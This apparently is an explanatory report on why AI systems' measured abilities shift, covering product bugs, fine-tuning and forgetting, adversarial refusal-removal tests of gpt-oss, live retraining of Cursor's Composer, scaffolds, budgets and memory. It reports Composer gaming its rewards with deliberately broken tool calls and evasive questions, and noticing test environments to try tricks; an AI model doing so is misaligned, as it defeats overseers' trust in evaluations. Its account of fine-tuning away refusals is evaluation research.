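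Human and automated code reviews and several kinds of software test failed to detect the bug. It appeared only after a session had been idle for more than an hour, so a test suite that starts every task in a fresh session would not trigger it. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug harder to find. One of them changed how the product displayed the model's reasoning, which happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions. Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause. It has since promised that more of its staff will use exactly the same version as the public.

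Each time the bug deleted reasoning, the service had to reprocess text that it would otherwise have cached. Anthropic believes this explains separate complaints that users were reaching their usage limits too quickly. Token counts are much less noisy than success rates, so monitoring them might have revealed the bug sooner, even while the agent was still completing its tasks.

Anthropic found the loss caused by the length instruction only later, by removing lines from the system prompt one at a time. If the 3% drop means 3 percentage points, an evaluation with a few hundred tasks, each run once, would probably miss it. But a company that runs 20 independent evaluations at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. Anthropic does not give a margin of error for the drop, but it saw the drop in both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, which makes chance a less likely explanation. Withdrawing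 the instruction also did little harm even if the alarm was false.

None of the three changes reached the API, so Model Equality Testing or log-probability tracking on the API should have found nothing, and a company that relied on these methods would have told its programmers that the model was fine. To detect these changes, an evaluator had to test Claude Code itself, with its default settings and in sessions long enough to include breaks.

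Users also looked for their own evidence. Stella Laurenzo, an AI engineer at the chip company AMD, analysed logs of Claude Code sessions. Logs of real work cover situations that a benchmark leaves out, such as a user resuming a session after a break. But the work changes from month to month. If a team writes new features in January and repairs old code in March, its agent may read more files and make more mistakes in March without having changed. Logs can also mislead when the product changes what it displays. For example, it may show less reasoning even if the model is reasoning as much as before.

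Benchmark results that appeared to show a decline were also disputed, because the earlier and later scores came from different sets of tasks. In an invented example, an agent solves 8 of 10 tasks in the first test and 26 of 40 in the second, so its score falls from 80% to 65%. The second test includes the original 10 tasks, and the agent again solves 8 of them, so it has solved 18 of the 30 new ones, or 60%. The new tasks were harder, and the results on the shared tasks give no evidence of a decline. But ten tasks are too few to rule one out, so the two scores do not show whether the agent got worse.

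## Changes to the weights: fine-tuning and learning during use

The faults and product changes that affected Claude did not change its weights. When a developer or customer retrains a model, the effects are harder to contain because training on one task changes weights that other tasks also depend on.

Fine-tuning repeats a simple cycle. The training software gives the model an example, calculates how far its output is from the desired one (the loss), and works out how the loss would change if each weight grew slightly. These numbers together form the gradient. The software then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. If *g* is the gradient for the trained task and *h* the gradient for some other task, one step of size *η* changes the loss on the other task by roughly

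−*η* × (*g* · *h*)

where the dot means multiplying the two numbers for each weight and adding up the products. Suppose a model has only two weights, with *g* = (3, 1) and *η* = 0.01. The loss on the trained task falls by 0.01 × (3 × 3 + 1 × 1), or 0.10. On a task with *h* = (2, −1) it falls by 0.05, although the training included no example of that task. On a task with *h* = (−2, 1) it rises by 0.05. Researchers call a helpful side effect transfer and a harmful one forgetting. In a real model the gradients change at every step, so nobody can predict the total effect from one calculation, and evaluators have to measure it.

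Some methods, such as LoRA, freeze the original weights and train a small set of additional ones. This makes the change easy to remove, but the added weights still affect every answer while they are in use.

Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's refusals. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that the weights that make a model refuse harmful requests are not separate from those that make it capable. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026) cites research in which fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets accidentally weakened refusals. A company that trains a model on its own support transcripts could therefore get a more helpful assistant that also complies with more harmful requests.

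OpenAI deliberately weakened refusals when it made GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.6 Sol trained further for use by security professionals. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*, the general version of Sol completed 1.5% of a set of sensitive requests. Without the safeguards around the model, it completed only 2.0% because the model itself still refused, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95%. Completion depends on both willingness and skill. GPT-5.6-Cyber also scored higher than Sol on a benchmark of turning known vulnerabilities into working attacks, which suggests some gain in skill, although any refusals would have lowered Sol's score there too. OpenAI repeated its dangerous-capability tests before the launch and, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often*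 (2026), placed the new model in the same risk category as Sol.

### A matrix of stages and tasks

Researchers who study continual learning record such effects in a matrix with one row per training stage and one column per task. Let *R*(*i*, *j*) be the score on task *j* after stage *i*. Stage 0 is the entry baseline, and stage *j* trains the model on task *j*. In this invented example, a company fine-tunes its coding model three times:

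| Stage | 1: Code repair | 2: Database queries | 3: Documentation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: entry baseline | 65% | 55% | 60% | 60% |
| 1: trained on code repair | 75% | 60% | 45% | 60% |
| 2: trained on database queries | 55% | 80% | 45% | 60% |
| 3: trained on documentation | 25% | 75% | 80% | 60% |

The average is 60% at every stage, but the model has lost most of its ability to repair code. If 80% of the company's work is code repair and the rest is split equally, the average weighted by use falls from 63.5% to 35.5%.

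Forgetting is the drop from a task's best earlier score to its score after the last stage, *N*:

*F*(*j*) = max *R*(*i*, *j*) − *R*(*N*, *j*), where the maximum covers all stages *i* before *N*

For code repair this is 75 − 25, or 50 points, and for database queries it is 80 − 75, or 5 points. The average over these two tasks is 27.5 points. It excludes documentation because the company has only just trained the model on that task.

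A related measure, backward transfer, compares the final score with the score right after the model trained on that task:

*BT*(*j*) = *R*(*N*, *j*) − *R*(*j*, *j*)

Backward transfer is −50 for code repair and −5 for database queries. Here it equals forgetting with the sign reversed, but the two measures differ if a task's score peaks at any stage other than right after training on that task. Backward transfer can also be positive, when later training improves an earlier skill.

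Forward transfer measures what earlier stages contributed to a task before the model trained on it:

*FT*(*j*) = *R*(*j* − 1, *j*) − *R*(0, *j*)

Training on code repair raised the system's score on database queries from 55% to 60%, a forward transfer of +5 points. Its score on documentation had fallen from 60% to 45% before the system was trained on documentation, a forward transfer of −15 points.

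The loss the company reports depends on the measure it chooses. Code repair is 50 points below its peak but 40 below the entry baseline, so a customer who never used the stage 1 model has lost only 40. The forgetting formula also slightly overstates the loss, because the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high by chance. If each score has a standard error of 3 points and the model's true performance doesn't change, the best of three earlier scores will be about 2.5 points above the true value on average, and the company would report that difference as forgetting.

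The matrix also covers only the tasks that someone included. It should have columns for skills that nobody meant to train, and at least two for refusals: how often the model declines harmful requests and how often it answers harmless ones. With only the first, a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

The stage 3 model may retain more code-repair ability than its 25% score shows. If fine-tuning a copy on 20 code-repair examples brings the score back to 70%, most of the skill was still in the weights.

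### Does fine-tuning teach or draw out?

When fine-tuning raises a score, the model may have learned a new ability, or the training may have brought out one it already had. Experiments with password-locked models suggested two signs that the ability was already there: a few examples are enough to raise the score, and the gain extends to tasks unlike those examples. A third sign is that prompting alone raises the score nearly as much.

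Suppose a company's model writes programs in COBOL, an old business language. The company tests it on new COBOL tasks and on tasks in Fortran, another old language that appears in none of the training examples. The figures are invented.

| Set-up | COBOL | Fortran |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 30% | 31% |
| Prompt with 20 COBOL examples | 52% | 48% |
| Fine-tuning on the same 20 examples | 55% | 50% |
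| Fine-tuning on 2,000 examples | 72% | 51% |

Most of the first 25-point gain on COBOL probably came from abilities the model already had. Twenty examples were enough to produce it, it carried over to Fortran, and a longer prompt achieved nearly as much. The model may simply have started checking its programs before submitting them. The next 17 points took a hundred times as many examples, and performance on Fortran barely improved, so the model probably learned facts about COBOL at this stage.

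Each kind of evidence can be misleading on its own. Fine-tuning on very few examples can still teach a model an isolated fact, such as the name of a new product. Needing many examples doesn't prove that the model was taught something new, since some hidden abilities, such as those of models password-locked from the start of their training, take more data to bring out.

If a model's scores rise on many unseen tasks after fine-tuning, the training may have taught it a general skill, such as planning, or drawn out one it already had. General skills transfer in either case, so transfer alone can't distinguish the two. The test tasks also have to be new to the model, because it could answer near-copies of the training examples from memory, which would look like transfer.

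Comparing fine-tuning with prompting is the most direct of the three methods, but a capable model can also learn new information from 20 examples in a prompt. If a prompt matches the fine-tuned score, the new weights were unnecessary, but a prompt that falls short proves little. An evaluator should therefore look for agreement among the three methods.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download and retrain them, and the developer cannot take them back. Tests of the released version are then weak evidence about the versions other people will make. Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers tried to estimate how dangerous such versions could become (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). They took the role of a skilled attacker,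 starting from a nearly finished version of the larger model. They assumed that the attacker had expert staff and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

The researchers first trained the model to stop refusing. Its refusal rate on unsafe requests fell to nearly zero, while its results on general benchmarks held up. They then trained separate versions to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity. They compared these with the original model, with o3 (a closed OpenAI model) and, in biology, with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. Some tests also had human expert scores for comparison.

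| gpt-oss after worst-case training, compared with | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| The original gpt-oss | Better on many tests | Slightly better on one set of tasks, within the margin of error |
| o3 | One point ahead on one internal test, behind on the others; about level on outside tests | Level or behind |
| Other open-weight models | Generally level or slightly ahead | Not compared |

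Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the biology gain to the removal of refusals and the use of a web browser. On one set of long biology questions, the original model scored zero because it refused them all, while the retrained model outperformed the human experts. An evaluator who used that zero as the entry baseline would count every uncensored copy as a huge gain in capability. In cybersecurity, the original model had never refused the test tasks, so removing refusals could not raise its score. It failed mostly because of general weaknesses, such as poor use of time and tools, which additional cybersecurity training did little to fix.

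OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities has a level called "High", which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below that level. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers reached the same conclusion about the retrained gpt-oss, and the results contributed to the decision to release the model.

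It is debatable how far these results can serve as a ceiling for later versions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the worst behaviour found in testing as typically only a lower bound on the worst possible. Tse and colleagues write that simulated attacks on the weights provide "tighter upper bounds". Strictly, the score from a simulated attack is also a lower bound, and it becomes an upper bound only if no outsider can do better than the testers. That was a fair assumption in August 2025, since OpenAI used its best training methods and a large budget. The assumption becomes weaker each year as methods improve and computing gets cheaper.

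Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may have fallen short because they had limited training data and used simple scaffolds, and because an attacker might restore biological knowledge that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. They report that gpt-oss was trained on about half as much of some biology material as OpenAI's o4-mini, yet the two models did similarly well on biology tests once neither refused, so adding such material later might help little. But halving a category of text is much milder than removing it, so the comparison cannot show what would happen if someone restored the most hazardous documents.

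OpenAI gave none of the other open models the same treatment as gpt-oss, which makes the comparison uneven. This probably makes gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to the other models than it was, so it does not undermine the claim that the release added little to the available capability. However, a series of releases could each raise that capability slightly and together raise it a great deal, which is why the researchers want developers to consider absolute risk as well.

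METR (2025) reviewed the method under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published review. METR made 17 recommendations. It reports that OpenAI's model card lists nine as adopted, although METR's own table adds up to eight. OpenAI asked only for suggestions that it could carry out within 14 business days. METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was wise, or consider better-funded actors, such as a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily and publishes the result for others to build on.

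METR's main remaining concern was that OpenAI had not published clear criteria for "High". OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds in advance for biology and chemistry, but did not share them. Outsiders can therefore compare a modified version of gpt-oss with the published scores but cannot tell which score would have changed OpenAI's decision.

By 2026 the idea had appeared in guidance for other developers. Tse and colleagues, who work at the Chinese organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.AI, call worst-case evaluation under adversarial fine-tuning a necessary step before an open-weight release. They want it to also cover other changes to the weights, such as storing them at lower precision or merging two models. They also recommend staged release and cite the example of Z.AI's GLM-5.3, which vetted security partners tested before the company published the weights. Thinking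 Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) likewise commits the company to staged releases. A staged release lets outsiders look for what the developer's own attack missed while the developer can still withhold the weights.

### Weights that learn from live use

The coding company Cursor retrains its model Composer on the way people use it. In March 2026 Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, reported that this could produce an improved version as often as every five hours. Each cycle has four steps:

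1. Collect billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current version, and turn the users' reactions into rewards.
2. Adjust all the weights to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely.
3. Run a set of tests, including the company's own CursorBench, to look for significant losses.
4. Release the new version if the results are good.

This comes close to the third level of continual learning, in which experience changes the weights. But each version of Composer stays fixed while people use it, and Cursor can test the next one before release.

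Cursor measured the effect on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, which gives different versions to different groups of users over the same period. Users kept the model's edits 2.28% more often and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and responses came 10.3% faster. This design suits the purpose because outside changes affect both groups alike. However, Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error, and do not say whether the percentages are relative changes or percentage points. The measures also resemble the user reactions that served as rewards. The results therefore show that Composer got better at earning approval, which is useful in a product but may not mean that it can solve harder problems.

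Composer also learned to earn rewards without doing the work. Cursor at first discarded examples in which the model had called a tool incorrectly, so Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided the bad reward. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. Later, Composer began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it was not penalized for code it had not written. The share of responses with edits fell sharply until Cursor changed the reward. A benchmark that counted unfinished edits as failures might have recorded this as a loss of ability, although only the model's behavior had changed. Cursor noticed the problem by monitoring live use, so pre-release tests had evidently not stopped it.

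The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes how refusals could erode in the same way. In its hypothetical example, users object when a coding assistant refuses a request, and many of them have legitimate reasons. If the assistant learns from their satisfaction, it will gradually refuse less, even though nobody has attacked it.

### The cost of testing every update

A system updated every five hours goes through 144 versions in a month. A paired test needs about 7,850 tasks to detect a drop of one percentage point with 80% power when 10% of tasks change result. Testing every version would take about 1.1 million task runs a month, or $565,000 at an assumed 50 cents per run. Even if no version were worse than the one before, tests at the 5% level would raise about seven false alarms a month. Safety tests that rely on human experts can take days, and by then several newer versions may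 have replaced the one being tested.

Comparing each version only with its predecessor can also miss a steady decline. Suppose every update lowers the score by 0.1 points. Detecting one such drop would take about 785,000 tasks, so each update passes, yet after 30 updates, in just over six days, the model has lost 3 points. A test against a fixed snapshot from before the decline would detect that loss with about 870 tasks. If the share of tasks whose result changes had doubled by then, the test would need about twice as many, which is still feasible. A company that updates its model this often should therefore keep one old version as a permanent reference.

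A company can save money by testing only some of the updates. If it tests every twentieth update and a fault lasts for six updates, or 30 hours, there is a 30% chance that a test falls within the faulty period. Otherwise the tests miss the fault, although users had to work with it the whole time.

Even testing every update would miss changes that the tests do not cover. Cursor says that existing benchmarks do not capture the communication style of Composer 2.5, a later version, or how well it matches its effort to the task. The model may also behave differently during tests. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, says the model can sometimes tell a simulated environment from a real one and then tries tricks to get a better reward.

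The usual shortcuts also work poorly when a model learns during use. Log-probability tracking can detect a single step of fine-tuning, so it would probably raise an alarm after almost every update without showing whether the model had improved or worsened. Tse and colleagues recommend new tests whenever the training data or methods change materially, but a model that learns from live use has new training data in every cycle. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests checking after each batch of updates whether the internal mechanisms behind refusals are still intact. This might take fewer resources than testing behaviour, but no existing tools can do it reliably.

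A model tested on the live service may also learn from the test if the service collects the evaluator's sessions along with everyone else's. Testing a separate copy avoids this, but an outside customer usually cannot obtain one. The customer may not even know which weights produced a given result, because a name such as "Composer 1.5" can cover many versions. Cursor could store every version and test the untested ones later if users complain.

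## Tools, scaffolds and the working environment

A system's results can also change when its weights stay the same. In September 2026, OpenAI's new model GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on a set of puzzle games in one scaffold and 99.9% in another, and the testers published both results on the same day.

### How a scaffold raises a score

A language model that multiplies two long numbers token by token often gets a digit wrong. If the scaffold lets it write and run a short program, the model only has to set up the calculation. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes a more elaborate case. It was published by ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the ARC-AGI benchmarks. ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions. In a scaffold called PRO-LONG, which lets models run code, Astra built its own tools for each game. For a maze with guards and moving patrols, it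 first wrote a program to find routes, then added others for combat and for the patrols, and checked their predictions against what happened in the game. The people who set the human baseline had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats these results as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

On long tasks, a scaffold can also help a model recover from errors. Suppose a task has 20 steps and the model gets each one right 97% of the time. If any mistake ruins the result, the model completes 0.97²⁰, or about 54%, of tasks. If the scaffold shows the model its error messages and it repairs half of its mistakes, it completes about 74%. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) analysed 1,634 transcripts from three benchmarks. Agents that fixed a failed tool call or a missed instruction partway through were 1.5 to 4 times as likely to succeed. This is a correlation,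 and it may arise because mistakes are easier to fix on easy tasks. In Starace's experiment, two scaffolds that made the model plan first needed fewer tool calls than a simple loop, and with them the model recovered from errors more often on the harder questions.

When a long session fills the context, the scaffold can drop the oldest messages or replace them with a summary (compaction). It also either keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the context or removes it after each action.

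Finally, a scaffold can let the system try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

If each attempt has a 20% chance of success, ten independent attempts raise the chance of at least one success to 89%. The user benefits only if a person or an automated check, such as a set of software tests, can identify an attempt that worked. Many short attempts also can't always replace a long one. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a simulated cyberattack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. Ten attempts at 3 million tokens each use as many tokens as one at 30 million, but on this evidence they would all have failed.

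A scaffold can raise a score for reasons unrelated to ability. Kapoor and colleagues found that an official scaffold for TAU-bench, a customer service benchmark, included benchmark tasks among its worked examples. They discovered this only after paying for the runs, and excluded the results. A company that switched to this scaffold between two tests could have mistaken a higher score caused by the leak for an improvement in ability.

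### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

People can solve all the games in ARC-AGI-3. The score compares the number of actions a system needs with the number human testers needed, so a system that explores inefficiently loses points even if it finishes a game.

ARC Prize ran Astra in two scaffolds. Its Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and carries forward the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses the model developer's features for managing context. For Astra, it preserved the model's reasoning between requests, in a form ARC Prize cannot read, and compacted long conversations.

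| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

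The two headline scores come from different effort levels. The Provider Adapter scored 36 points higher than the Standard harness at "max" effort and 45 points higher at "high". Effort level made a large difference in the Standard harness but almost none with the Provider Adapter, where even the lowest score was close to the maximum score. ARC Prize bases each result on a single run, so differences of a point or two between the Provider Adapter scores mean little.

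Across the 167 combinations of game and effort level that Astra solved in both harnesses, the Provider Adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens, so their higher scores did not come from a larger token budget.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had explained the likely mechanism in July. At the time, the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model still received its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again at each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and turned on compaction, the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rose from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games, and it used a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI doesn't report a separate score for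 each setting, so the contribution of each is unknown.

ARC Prize treats the Standard harness as the like-for-like test because every developer's model gets the same interface and must select what to keep in memory. It also wants to measure the model's general intelligence rather than the ingenuity of the people who built its scaffold. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* illustrates the concern with a test in which Claude Opus 4.6, using a hand-crafted harness, scored 97.1% on a game the harness's builders knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

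The choice of harness greatly affects how much progress Astra seems to represent. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in the Standard harness, so Astra's gain in the same harness is about 55 points. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports, including TNW's own, compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, which gives a gain of about 92 points.

There is also a good case for counting 99.9% as the system's capability, since the Provider Adapter relies on documented features that any developer can use. OpenAI trains its models to work with retained reasoning and uses the same settings in ChatGPT and Codex, its coding agent. Without these settings, the test measures Astra under conditions that users of those products rarely meet. Retained reasoning and compaction also contain no information about any game, unlike the hand-crafted harness, which failed on a new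 game because it contained strategies for the old one.

François Chollet, co-founder of ARC Prize, made a similar distinction after OpenAI's July experiment. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he rules out harnesses built for the benchmark but accepts general settings available to all API users. He acknowledged that different settings for different developers could make comparisons uneven, but considered this acceptable if testers report the settings and costs. Identical settings can also make comparisons uneven, because discarding the reasoning does more harm to a model trained to rely on it.

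99.9% is therefore the better figure for a customer who wants to know what Astra can do, provided the customer's own software uses the same features. Measuring how much Astra improved on Sol with these features would require running Sol in the Provider Adapter on the same games. OpenAI's 38.3% for Sol can't be used for this comparison because it comes from the public games, which ARC Prize considers harder than the semi-private ones it used for Astra's scores. Budgets may also have differed. ARC Prize's testing policy limits a run to $10,000, but every run in the table cost more.

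### Other tests with the same model

Most scaffold changes have smaller effects, and some have no detectable effect. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (METR, 2026) tested whether METR's own simple scaffolds make models look less capable than they are. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, a loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. It ran GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe, which generates several possible actions at each step and carries out the highest-rated one.

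To measure the uncertainty, METR used a bootstrap, recalculating the time horizons on many random resamples of the data. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, about what chance would give. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, which favours METR's scaffold, but the difference is not statistically significant. One possible reason that neither Claude Code nor Codex showed a clear advantage is that people normally supervise them, whereas METR's tasks run unattended. At the end of many runs, GPT-5 in Codex offered further help even though there was no user.

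The HAL team got a very different result with the same model and the same product. Its post *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* compares Claude Code with CORE-Agent, the team's standard scaffold for CORE-Bench. The benchmark asks agents to reproduce results from scientific papers using the papers' code and data. These are the scores before the team corrected some grading errors:

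| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |

The percentages are based on 45 tasks, so the 36-point gain for Opus 4.5 is 16 tasks, while the loss for Opus 4.1 is only four tasks and could be due to chance. A company that upgraded from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5 would have recorded a 9-point loss if it used CORE-Agent and a 36-point gain if it used Claude Code.

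The HAL team was unsure why Claude Code did so much better with Opus 4.5. Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work with its own product, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models but hindered stronger ones. METR's result counts somewhat against the first explanation, because a model tuned for Claude Code should have done better there than in ReAct, but it doesn't rule that explanation out because the tasks were different. Claude Code's advantage seems to depend on the tasks and on the scaffold it is compared with.

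Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that switching the scaffold changed SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Epoch recommends using a standard scaffold to compare models and a leading product such as Claude Code to find out what the best systems can do.

A new scaffold may also affect cost more than the score. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, pass rates for the same model differed by at most 8 percentage points between scaffolds, but tokens used per solved task differed by up to a factor of 40. If a company limits spending per task, a scaffold that uses more tokens can lower the score by running out of budget, even though it would have done just as well without the limit.

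### Scores at different budgets

The computing budget can decide whether a system appears to have improved at all. In AISI's tests on cybersecurity tasks, the success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the tokens used, so each doubling of the budget added about the same number of points. If *S*₁ is the score at 1 million tokens and *g* the gain per doubling, the score at *t* million tokens is

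*S*(*t*) = *S*₁ + *g* × log₂ *t*

until the curve levels off. Suppose a system gains 4 points per doubling in January. By July it gains 8, but it starts from a lower score:

| Budget (tokens) | January | July | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 40% | 36% | −4 |
| 2 million | 44% | 44% | 0 |
| 4 million | 48% | 52% | +4 |
| 16 million | 56% | 68% | +12 |

An evaluator who tests with a single budget could correctly report a loss, no change or a large gain, depending on the budget. The complete curves show that in July a company that allows its agent 1 million tokens per task has a worse product, while an attacker who can use 16 million has a better one.

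The invented figures resemble the pattern on FrontierMath, where newer models made better use of large budgets. In its cybersecurity tests, AISI estimated the length of task that the best current models complete 80% of the time. The estimate was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. The trend among models released over the previous year was also about 60% steeper with the larger budget. The measured speed of progress therefore depends partly on how many tokens the evaluator allows.

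A low token budget is still useful for distinguishing between systems that would otherwise solve nearly every task. AISI kept the limit of 2.5 million tokens for some comparisons because success rates without it were too high to calculate a time horizon.

More computing does not always improve performance. When Kapoor and colleagues raised reasoning effort, accuracy stayed the same or fell in 21 of 36 comparisons. AISI thinks extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code.

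A curve of performance against token use can also suggest that the budget was too small. METR's curve for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code was still rising near the limit of 8 million tokens, but when METR repeated the test with 32 million, the preliminary time horizon barely changed. A rising curve is a reason to test a larger budget, but the larger budget may not improve the result.

Running a single agent once on eight of HAL's benchmarks costs a median of about $800, according to *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026), so five repetitions would cost about $4,000. Evaluators also have to choose whether to measure budgets in tokens or dollars. OpenAI has cut the price of its model o3 by 80% since release, so the same money now buys five times as many tokens. Plotting performance against dollars shows this improvement for customers, even though the system itself has not changed, as a plot against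 tokens would show.

### Changes in the environment

A system's score can change even when the model, scaffold and budget stay the same, because something outside the system has changed. One CORE-Bench task required a dataset from a web address that no longer works, so even a perfect agent would now fail it. The HAL team also notes that tasks get harder as more websites add CAPTCHAs, which are meant to block automated programs.

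Software changes can have the same effect. Kapoor and colleagues describe an update to OpenAI's API that removed one setting and broke several scaffolds at once. A change in permissions, such as an expired password for a test database, can also have this effect.

Kapoor and colleagues analysed transcripts from three benchmarks and found at least one obstacle in the working environment, such as a crashed browser or an unavailable file, in roughly 40% of failed tasks. These obstacles did not necessarily cause the failures, since an agent may get past an obstacle and then make a mistake of its own.

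An easy precaution is to store a correct solution for each task and run it, without any model, before every test. If the stored solution worked in January and fails in July, the environment has probably changed, and testers can't use the task to compare the agent's abilities on the two dates. This check does not detect changes that make a task easier.

Internet access can make a task much easier if the answers are online. Kapoor and colleagues found eight cases on AssistantBench, a benchmark of web research tasks, in which agents located the official answer on the dataset site Hugging Face or in a paper. Eight cases are few, but copies of a benchmark tend to spread over time. Suppose an agent can solve 60% of its tasks without looking up the answers in both January and July. If in July it can look up the answers to 10% of all tasks, and these are as hard as the rest, its score rises to 64%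 (0.10 × 100% + 0.90 × 60%) with no change in the agent.

SWE-bench Verified has a similar problem even without the internet. Its tasks are real bugs in public software, and the later history of each code repository contains the human programmers' fix. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes how Epoch keeps agents from finding the fix. Epoch runs each task in a container, a sealed software environment with the versions of other programs that the task specifies. It cuts off network access and deletes all the repository's history after the date of the bug report. Sixteen of the 500 tasks do not run reliably in this set-up, some because their tests need the network, so Epoch leaves them out.

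These measures make the test more repeatable but less realistic. At work, programmers and most coding agents can read current documentation, look up error messages and install newer versions of packages. An agent that is good at finding such help loses that advantage in the container, and the sealed test will not detect improvements to the vendor's search tool.

An evaluator can keep the test more realistic by letting the agent use the web but blocking sites that carry the answers. Epoch notes that someone has to keep updating the blocklist, because the web is so large that copies of the answers can appear anywhere. If the list grows between January and July, the agent has a slightly different web to work with in July. Blocking a whole site also removes legitimate help, such as the models and data that programmers get from Hugging Face. ARC Prize does not enable web search, partly because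 an agent's searches could reveal the semi-private tasks to outsiders.

For tasks that need websites, the evaluator can save copies of the pages and serve those instead of the live ones. The agent then sees the same pages on both dates, but only those that someone saved. A shop's search box, for example, will not work unless the evaluator has also copied the software behind it. Another method is replay, in which the test software stores the response to each request and returns it when the agent makes the same request again. This works well for a fixed series of steps, but a better agent may take a route that nobody recorded. It then gets an error message where the live site would have given it an answer, so replay can lower the score of an agent that has improved.

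A company whose agent works on the web can run most of its tests on saved pages and a smaller set on live sites. If the score on saved pages stays at 70% while the live score falls from 68% to 50%, the company should check the websites and permissions first. But the agent may have become worse at something only live sites require, such as waiting for a slow page to load. To find out, the company can run its January snapshot of the agent on the live sites in the same week.

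## Memory and accumulated experience

An agent's capabilities can also change because of its own past work. If it keeps notes, it may solve more tasks in July than in January with the same weights, scaffold and websites. It may solve fewer if the notes are wrong or it applies them to tasks they don't fit.

### From a finished task to a later action

A memory system records text after a task, selects what to keep, and retrieves some of it when a new task arrives. The scaffold adds the retrieved text to the model's context, so the model chooses its next action based on a different input.

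*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple version of this cycle. After each task, a language model judges whether the agent succeeded, because normal use provides no answer key. The model then writes several short notes, with strategies from successes and pitfalls from failures, and the system stores them all. For a new task, the system looks up the most similar past tasks and inserts their notes into the agent's instructions. Other systems store whole past solutions, or reusable routines and pieces of code.

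Any of these steps can fail while the others work. The judge in ReasoningBank was right about only 72.7% of a set of online shopping tasks. A correct note has no effect if the search does not find it, and an irrelevant note can do harm if the search returns it. An evaluator should log which notes the system retrieved for each task, because the score alone does not show which step failed.

### Agents that improve through their own work

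Ouyang and colleagues tested four set-ups with three models on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on realistic websites. The weights are the same within each column:

| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 40.5% | 46.7% | 41.7% |
| Past solutions (Synapse) | 42.1% | 47.7% | 42.6% |
| Routines from successful tasks (AWM) | 44.1% | 47.6% | 40.8% |
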